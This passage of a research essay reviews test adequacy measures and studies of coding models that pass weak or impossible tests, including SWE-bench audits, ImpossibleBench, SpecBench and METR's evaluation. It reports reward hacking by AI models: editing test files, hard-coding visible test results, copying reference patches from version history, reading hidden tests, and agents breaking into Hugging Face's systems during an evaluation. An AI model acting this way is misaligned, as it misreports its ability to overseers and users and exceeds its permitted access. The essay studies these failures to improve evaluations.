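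The assertion about Ben changes none of the scores, although it is the only one that detects a program that charges him. All four measures are based on the code as written, and the printed function never touches Ben's account, so they don't count effects that the correct program doesn't have.

Molina and colleagues' own measure, state field coverage, avoids part of this problem by starting from the stored data instead of the statements. Each class, or type of object, declares fields that hold its data. Their tool reads the source code and calculates the share of those fields that an assertion can access. Fields that lead through a collection count twice, once for access and once for going through the items. Java's linked list has six fields, and three of them lead through its items, so the total is nine. A check that the list is empty reads one of the nine, or 11%. A check that its recorded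 size matches its actual number of items covers four, or 44%.

Of these measures, state field coverage is closest to the share of variables that a reward constrains. If a bank class stored its accounts in a list, the score would stay below 100% until some assertion went through the list, which might prompt a tester to check Ben's balance. But the measure ignores returned values, so the two original assertions about messages would score 0%.

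### Code coverage and detected faults

In *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) tested whether code coverage predicts how many faults a test suite detects. They drew 31,000 random suites from the existing tests of five Java programs, which ranged from about 80,000 to 724,000 lines. For each program, they drew 1,000 suites of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30, and so on.

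They then measured each suite's coverage and the share of mutants it detected. They calculated that share first out of all mutants, then out of only those in code the suite executed. The table gives the correlation of each share with statement coverage, which is nearly the same as line coverage. A value of 1 means the suites rank in the same order by coverage as by fault detection, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.

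| Program | All mutants | Mutants in executed code |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Closure Compiler | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

These figures are not adjusted for suite size. A suite with more tests usually executes more code and detects more faults, which could produce a correlation even if coverage added no information. When Inozemtseva and Holmes compared only suites with the same number of tests, the correlations always fell, usually to low or moderate levels. They fell to almost zero in Joda Time, while the correlation for all mutants in Apache POI remained between 0.46 and 0.85. Branch coverage and a stricter criterion gave similar results to statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes conclude that coverage is useful for finding undertested code but is a poor target.

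HSQLDB's negative correlation shows that a test suite can execute more code yet check it less effectively. Its higher-coverage suites tended to detect a smaller share of the faults in the code they ran.

The study can't show what happens when no test checks an effect. Inozemtseva and Holmes assumed that any mutant the program's full suite failed to detect was equivalent to the original, and excluded it. In Apache POI, this removed 35% of the mutants. Some of those probably behaved like the original, but others may have changed a variable that no test checked.

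Controlling for size may also understate the value of coverage. Developers raise coverage mainly by adding tests, and random suites of the same size from the same program may differ little in coverage, which makes any relationship harder to detect. *Code coverage for suite evaluation by developers* (2014) avoids this by comparing suites across many open-source projects. It finds that coverage predicts the share of mutants detected, and that statement coverage predicts it better than block, branch or path coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes note that adding suite size to that study's model didn't improve its predictions, but caution that size and coverage may be too closely correlated to separate their effects.

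*Should We Use Mutation Score Instead of Coverage* (2015), a response to online discussions of the dispute, describes the strong relationship between raw coverage and mutation score as Inozemtseva and Holmes's main result. The two studies are compatible because coverage can help distinguish a neglected project from a well-tested one and still be of little use for choosing between two suites of 100 tests for the same program.

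### Mutants and real faults

Both studies used mutants in place of real faults. In *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (2018) found only a weak correlation between mutation score and the detection of real faults. However, the suites with the highest mutation scores detected significantly more real faults than random suites of the same size. A small difference in score may therefore mean little, but a top score is still worth having. Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), who compared coverage-based, mutation-based and random testing, say the relationship between suite size, coverage and fault detection is still disputed.

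In seven Java projects, Schuler and Zeller found that tests executed an average of 67% of statements but checked only 43%. When they deleted three quarters of the assertions, checked coverage fell by 23% and the mutation score by 14%. Many assertions must therefore have checked the same statements, so the number of assertions is a poor guide to how much a suite checks.

Molina and colleagues measured state field coverage for 83,032 assertions from 17 projects. The average was 14%, although six projects scored 0% because the classes under test had no fields. As they added randomly chosen tests, state field coverage and the mutation score rose together, with a correlation of about 0.45 across projects. Within most projects the correlation was above 0.96, but larger suites raise both numbers, so suite size confounds this result, the same problem that Inozemtseva and Holmes identified.

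To separate the effects of the two kinds of coverage, Molina and colleagues took tests with similar statement coverage and selected some by state field coverage and others at random. Selection by state field coverage detected mutants more efficiently in 8 of 10 projects with the first 10% of tests, and in 6 with all the tests included, when only their order differed.

They also tested state field coverage on 27 real bugs. Running tests in order of this coverage exposed the bug sooner than random order in 17 cases and later in 10. They report that the 17 successes needed 34.7 times fewer tests on average, but a few extreme cases account for most of that average. In one, the bug appeared after 2 tests instead of about 507. The median improvement among the 17, calculated from their published figures, was a factor of about 1.9. The share of stored data that assertions read therefore appears to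 provide some information about missed faults, but not enough to reliably predict whether a suite will catch a particular one.

How much unchecked code researchers find also depends on their method. Maton, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2025), in *Where Tests Fall Short*, applied three methods to the same 30 Java classes. The first traces dependencies back from the assertions, as Schuler and Zeller did. The second deletes lines and keeps each deletion that leaves the test results unchanged. The third removes or replaces one statement at a time, restoring each one before changing the next.

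| Method | Executed statements that seem unchecked | Median mutation score of those statements |
|---|---|---|
| Trace dependencies | 31% | 0.76 |
| Delete lines cumulatively | 39% | 0.50 |
| Change one statement at a time | 5% | 0.32 |

The three methods mostly flagged different statements. Even the two that agreed most had only 21% of their combined statements in common. More than half of the statements found by cumulative deletion came from a single large class. In the first row, the tests detected a median of 76% of the mutants in supposedly unchecked code, so many of those statements were not free. Even with the complete source code and an agreed set of tests, an experimenter could find that the tests left 5% or 39% unchecked, depending on the method.

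### From mistakes to deliberate searches

These software studies compared a count of unchecked variables with the number of faults that the tests missed, which the experiments with agents have not done. But the faults were mutants or programmers' mistakes, and neither kind comes from a search for gaps in the tests.

Suppose a program updates 20 variables and its tests check 10 of them perfectly. If a mistake is equally likely to affect any one variable, the tests miss half of all mistakes. Checking nine more variables lowers that to one in twenty. But if an optimiser can save time by not updating the twentieth variable, which is still unchecked, it will skip that update undetected whether the tests check 10 variables or 19. The share of unchecked variables predicts how many random mistakes the tests miss, but an optimiser needs only one unchecked variable that is worth exploiting.

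The contrast is less sharp for a programmer who keeps editing until the tests pass. Each round of edits removes faults that the tests detect and leaves the others, so the faults that remain are increasingly in whatever the tests don't check. This is a mild form of optimisation pressure, even though the programmer isn't trying to exploit anything.

A mutation tool makes small changes to a program that already works, while an agent that writes the whole program can give it a wider range of effects, including some that no correct version would have, such as charging Ben. To count what a test suite leaves free, an experimenter should therefore list everything the agent's program could change, including files and other accounts, and not only what the correct program changes.

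## Coding models scored by incomplete tests

Researchers have made similar comparisons with programs written by language models. They usually add tests to a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models, and rescore the programs that had already passed. In some recent studies, the model also trains on the tests or revises its work against them, so the wrong programs come partly from a search for code that passes them.

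### Rescoring the same programs with more tests

HumanEval is a set of 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) raised the average to 764.1. They showed ChatGPT the correct solution to each task, had it suggest about 30 inputs, and made small changes to those inputs to produce many more. A program passed if it returned the same value as the correct solution on every input.

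One task asks for the elements that two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT's program sorted them and then converted the result to a Python set, which does not preserve order. The program passed all the original tests but failed an added test in which both lists contained 6, 8 and 1.

GPT-4's programs passed 145 tasks (88.4%) with the original tests and 125 (76.2%) with the added ones, so 20 of the 145 programs that first passed, or 14%, were wrong. Liu, Xia and colleagues also looked for smaller test suites that would catch nearly as many errors. The table converts their published pass rates into numbers of programs.

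| Tests kept | Tests per task | Wrong GPT-4 programs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Original tests only | 9.6 | 0 |
| Enough to match the full suite's branch coverage | 11.3 | 4 |
| Enough to catch the same mutants | 11.4 | 9 |
| Enough to catch the same wrong programs by other models | 13.8 | 16 |
| Enough for all three | 16.1 | 17 |
| Full suite | 764.1 | 20 |

Six or seven extra tests per task caught 17 of the 20 wrong programs, and the remaining 748 caught only three more. The drop is partly because the researchers chose the small suites after seeing which tests caught something. If the tests had been added in random order, it would probably have taken more of them to catch 17.

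Branch coverage was the worst guide of the three. Fewer than two extra tests per task were enough to match the full suite's coverage, but they caught only 4 of the 20. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which trains a model to write tests, bases 80% of the reward on the mutation score and 20% on the share of tests that a correct program passes. It gives coverage no weight as a precaution, because a model rewarded for coverage could execute a line and assert only that the result exists.

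GPT-4 wrote each program in one attempt, without revising it against the tests, so the 20 wrong programs are mistakes rather than the result of a search for programs that pass. The added tests also cover only new inputs and don't check any additional effects of the programs.

### Looking for a wrong patch that passes

SWE-bench uses larger tasks, taken from the histories of 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a project's code and a report of a bug or missing feature, then writes a patch, which is a set of changes to the code. SWE-bench runs tests from the project to determine whether the patch passes. The reference patch is the one that human developers wrote.

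In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write more tests for two subsets of the benchmark. They ran these tests on the reference patches and on coding agents' patches that had passed the original tests. When a reference patch and an agent's patch gave different results, two of the researchers checked whether the original tests were at fault. They found inadequate tests in 36 tasks, some of which belong to both subsets.

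| Subset | Tasks | Tasks with inadequate tests | Passing patches on those tasks | Patches that then failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Lite | 300 | 23 | 599 | 170 (28%) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 26 | 584 | 92 (16%) |

In one task, a curve-fitting function had to handle missing values. The original test used data with values missing from both x and y. One agent's patch worked in that case but crashed when values were missing only from x.

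The percentages in the last column apply only to the tasks with inadequate tests, so the share of wrong patches across the whole benchmark must be lower. Yu and colleagues' total of 345 wrong patches is also larger than the table implies, because it includes errors from the software that reads the test logs. But their method can detect a weak test suite only if some agent has submitted a wrong patch that passes it.

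Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic-SWE*, removed that limit by searching for wrong patches. They examined 17,861 tasks from three collections used to train coding agents. Every task had passed the standard check that its tests fail on the faulty code and pass on the reference patch. They gave a language model the tests, the reference patch and a working copy of the project, and had it write and score plausible but wrong patches. On 5,351 tasks (30%), a wrong patch earned full reward.

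That is far more than the 5% to 8% of tasks that Yu and colleagues found. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the tasks differ and human engineers had already screened SWE-bench Verified. The language model may also have misjudged which patches were wrong. Still, a deliberate search should find more gaps than honest attempts do, and the only incorrect code the standard check covers is the original faulty code.

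### Training on weak and strengthened tests

Liu, Wang and colleagues then repaired the weak test suites by adding checks that rejected the wrong patches. Each check had to follow from the bug report or the software's established public behaviour, and the reference patch still had to pass. This worked for 4,909 of the 5,351 suites.

The researchers used the repaired suites in a controlled training experiment. They trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B, a small language model, on the same 4,889 tasks, rewarding one copy based on the original tests and the other based on the strengthened ones. They removed a task from the training set once all eight of the model's attempts in a group passed. They measured progress on 483 problems from SWE-bench Verified that were not in the training data.

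By step 250, the copy with the original tests had mastered 40.9% of its tasks, compared with 29.0% for the copy with strengthened tests, each measured by its own reward. But the copy with the original tests did worse on unseen problems, never scoring above 55.5% in 350 steps, while the copy with strengthened tests scored 59.1% at step 200.

Liu, Wang and colleagues interpret the 12-point difference in mastery as an estimate of how much of the first copy's success was false. The tasks were identical, so differences in the bug reports or the code can't explain it. But the comparison measures exploitation only indirectly. A direct measure would count the fully rewarded patches that fail the strengthened tests and track whether their share rises during training.

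The copy trained with weak tests could also have scored lower on new problems without learning to exploit anything. Once a task leaves the training set after a false success, the model can learn nothing more from it, so this copy may have fallen behind partly because it stopped practising on problems it hadn't solved. Most of the project's comparisons use only one training run for each condition.

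This is nevertheless the closest published experiment to a dose-response test, with the strength of the tests as the dose and exploitation as the response. It has only two doses, so we can't tell whether exploitation falls steadily as tests improve, levels off, or stays high until the last exploitable gap in the tests closes.

In the same project, the researchers constrained one free variable. The agent writes commands in a fixed format, and the program that reads them repairs some formatting errors. Since the reward depended on the repaired command, the agent's raw output could become malformed without lowering the reward. In a training run on 160 tasks, the reward levelled off at 74.5%, then began to collapse in the 42nd pass through the tasks as formatting problems appeared. When the researchers also required the raw output to be well formed, the reward climbed slowly to around 80% and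 did not collapse.

The first run looks more like drift than loophole exploitation, because an agent exploiting a loophole would have no reason to ruin its own reward. Training reinforced malformed commands that appeared in successful attempts as much as everything else in those attempts. Constraining the command format helped, but nobody had listed format among the things the reward ignored until training had gone wrong.

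### More visible tests, the same hidden tests

Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, tried three levels of test strength without training any models. Their benchmark has 30 tasks in which an agent builds a whole program, such as a database or a compiler, from a written specification. The agent can run a visible test suite any number of times and revise its code after each run. A hidden suite then measures how well the program works. The visible tests check each feature separately and the hidden ones combine features, but both follow from the same specification. Zhao and colleagues measure exploitation as the difference between the two pass rates, which they call the reward hacking gap.

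For a database, the visible tests might separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering groups. Some agents wrote separate code for each operation, with no shared record of the columns. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. Similarly, the trains at the railway junction crashed even though each switch passed its own check.

The researchers expanded the visible tests in two steps, first adding tests that combined features and then adding harder combinations similar to those in the hidden suite. The hidden suite stayed the same. The gap fell from 35 percentage points to 9 in the database task, rose by 25 points in the C compiler task, and hardly changed in several others.

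The suggested explanation is that more tests help an agent that could have built the combinations but had no incentive to, and can make things worse for one that struggles to pass all the tests at once. That seems plausible, but the gap between visible and hidden scores is an awkward measure here, because it can shrink when the hidden score rises or when the visible score falls, and only a higher hidden score is an improvement for the user.

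The benchmark also offers a rough comparison between programs of different sizes. The last column below is calculated from the published averages.

| Size of reference program | Average lines of code | Average visible tests | Visible tests per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 lines | 5,100 | 53 | 10.4 |
| 10,000 to 25,000 lines | 13,800 | 66 | 4.8 |
| Over 25,000 lines | 45,600 | 54 | 1.2 |

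The larger programs have about as many visible tests as the smaller ones, so each test has to constrain more code. The gap that 90% of runs stay below also rises by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. We would expect this if the claim about free variables were true. But a 45,000-line compiler is also harder to write than a small parser, and program size explains only about a fifth of the variation.

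Weaker models had larger gaps, even though nearly all models scored close to the maximum on the visible tests. Much of the gap probably comes from programs that the agent was unable to finish properly, because stronger models should have had larger gaps if the only cause were skill at finding loopholes. Zhao and colleagues say that deliberate exploits were rare and programs with poorly connected features were much more common.

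In one of the rare exploits, an agent working on the C compiler first wrote a genuine compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. After additional search, a later version stored the expected results of the visible tests and looked them up, passing 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept the later version because it compared candidates only by their visible scores.

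### Tests that constrain the wrong things

The studies so far looked for tests that accept wrong programs. Tests can also reject correct ones by constraining variables the user doesn't care about.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or the description for 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the problems, the tests required particular implementation details, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description didn't mention. The remaining 5.1% had miscellaneous flaws.

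OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those that a strong model often failed, so they are not a random sample and are more likely than the others to have unfair tests. The flawed problems make up about 16% of the full set of 500, which is a minimum because the audit didn't examine the rest. The audit would also tend to miss tests that are too easy to satisfy, since a model is less likely to fail those.

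In one flawed problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. The tests therefore constrain the function's name, which lowers n − k by one. This doesn't benefit the user, just as the household gained nothing when the kitchen robot's designer constrained the radio.

In another problem, the reference patch fixes three faults and the tests check all three, but the description given to the model covers only one. The tests constrain things somebody cared about, so the mistake is in the description. Liu, Wang and colleagues found 1,233 such training tasks and repaired them by rewriting the bug reports to state what the tests required.

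An overly specific test can also reward a model for having seen the answer before. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI's staff considered almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the tests require a parameter named `edit_only` that the description doesn't call for. The model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the published software. OpenAI found that every leading model it tested could reproduce parts of some problems or their reference patches.

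OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, in the same article. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in its next audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. A filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. Investigators using AI agents confirmed 200 of these, or 27.4% of the benchmark, while human engineers confirmed 249, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken.

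The audit sorts the flaws into four types:

- Tests that demand unstated implementation details.
- Descriptions that omit something the tests require.
- Tests that check too little of the requested feature.
- Descriptions that point towards the wrong behaviour.

Only the third type leaves too many variables unconstrained. It was the most common human label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the investigators using agents assigned it to 4.1%. So for most of the broken tasks, adding more assertions of the same kind would not have helped, and counting unconstrained variables would not have identified the fault.

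These rates don't show that weak tests are rare. Liu, Wang and colleagues looked for weak tests by writing wrong patches, and found them in 30% of their training tasks. OpenAI's reviewers worked from the description, the tests, the reference patch and models' earlier attempts. A reviewer can spot a strict test when a sensible attempt fails it, but spots a weak one only by noticing that a passing patch is wrong. The two projects also examined different tasks, so it's hard to say how much of the difference comes from the method.

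### Tests that no correct program can pass

A passing score usually doesn't show whether the model solved the problem or found a shortcut. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, removed the ambiguity by making the tests contradict the specification. The one-off version changed the expected answer in a single test, and the conflicting version added a test that contradicted an existing one. The models were told to follow the specification over the tests and not to edit the tests, so any pass revealed a shortcut.

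GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench and 54% of the conflicting ones. On one-off tasks based on LiveCodeBench, a set of short algorithm problems, it passed only 2.9%.

The richer environment is only one possible explanation for this difference. SWE-bench tasks involve whole projects with many files, while the LiveCodeBench tasks involved one file, but the models also had tools only on SWE-bench, and the tasks differ in difficulty. The simpler setting had plenty of loopholes too. When Zhong and colleagues used a looser prompt on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5 passed 92% of them. With the strictest prompt, which told it to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, it passed 1%.

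The tests and the possible programs were the same in both cases, so the number of free variables was too. Changing only the wording of the instructions moved the rate of exploitation across nearly its whole range. The option to flag a faulty task for human review also lowered GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9%, but it had a much smaller effect on Claude Opus 4.1.

These rates don't apply directly to ordinary programming. An impossible task leaves the model no legitimate way to earn the reward, so the rates measure what a model does when honest work fails, not how often a normal test suite contains a gap worth exploiting. The models also date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

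Zhong and colleagues sorted the shortcuts by method. In some runs, the model edited the test files. In others, it left them unchanged and made the program recognise the situation being tested, keep a record of earlier calls, or change how Python compares values. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, editing the tests accounted for more than 79% of the shortcuts taken by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder. GPT-5 and o3 used each method in more than 14% of cases.

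Which defence worked depended on where the exploited variable was. Making the test files read-only prevented edits to them, so it helped most with Claude Opus 4.1, but it did not stop shortcuts inside the program. Hiding the tests brought the exploit rate close to zero for the models tested. It also lowered their scores on the original, solvable tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to check their work.

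### Outside the program

Some shortcuts use a project's version history instead of the program or the test files. A coding agent often works in a copy of the project that includes its full history, which may contain the reference patch. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the version history.

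Liu, Wang and colleagues measured how much access to the later history and the network matters. They ran a Qwen3.8-27B agent on 60 SWE-bench Pro trials in the default environment, then again after removing that history and blocking network access.

| Result in 60 trials | Default environment | Isolated environment |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 39 | 30 |
| Used any shortcut | 19 | 0 |
| Found the reference patch in the history | 17 | 0 |
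| Read the reference tests | 13 | 0 |
| Obtained source code over the network | 7 | 0 |

Some runs used more than one route, so the last three rows add up to more than 19. Isolation lowered the pass rate from 65% to 50%.

Even a perfect test suite would accept a copied reference patch, because the patch is a correct program. The copying matters to a researcher who wants to measure the agent's ability and to a trainer who wants the agent to learn to solve problems, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the bug fixed. For the researcher and the trainer, the true objective includes how the agent arrived at the patch, which the tests don't check.

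METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had a related difficulty when it tried to estimate the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that this is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that a model can complete half the time. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Cheating meant exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task prohibited.

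| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The first and last estimates come from the same model runs but differ by a factor of at least 24. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. A few long tasks strongly influence the result. According to The Decoder, only five of the suite's 228 tasks are 16 hours or longer, and excluding the cheating runs left no data for several of the informative long tasks.

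The factor of 24 therefore shows that a score from automated tests can depend heavily on somebody examining the runs afterwards, but it does not measure how common the cheating was. METR adds that the wording of the instructions may also affect how often a model cheats, which is consistent with the large effect of prompts on GPT-5.

In one of METR's tasks, the model used its intermediate submissions to learn about a hidden test suite. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated shortcuts in Zhong and colleagues' experiment, but a hidden file is still part of the environment if the agent can find a way to read it.

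In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Those systems were outside the test environment, so no list of the environment's variables would have included them.
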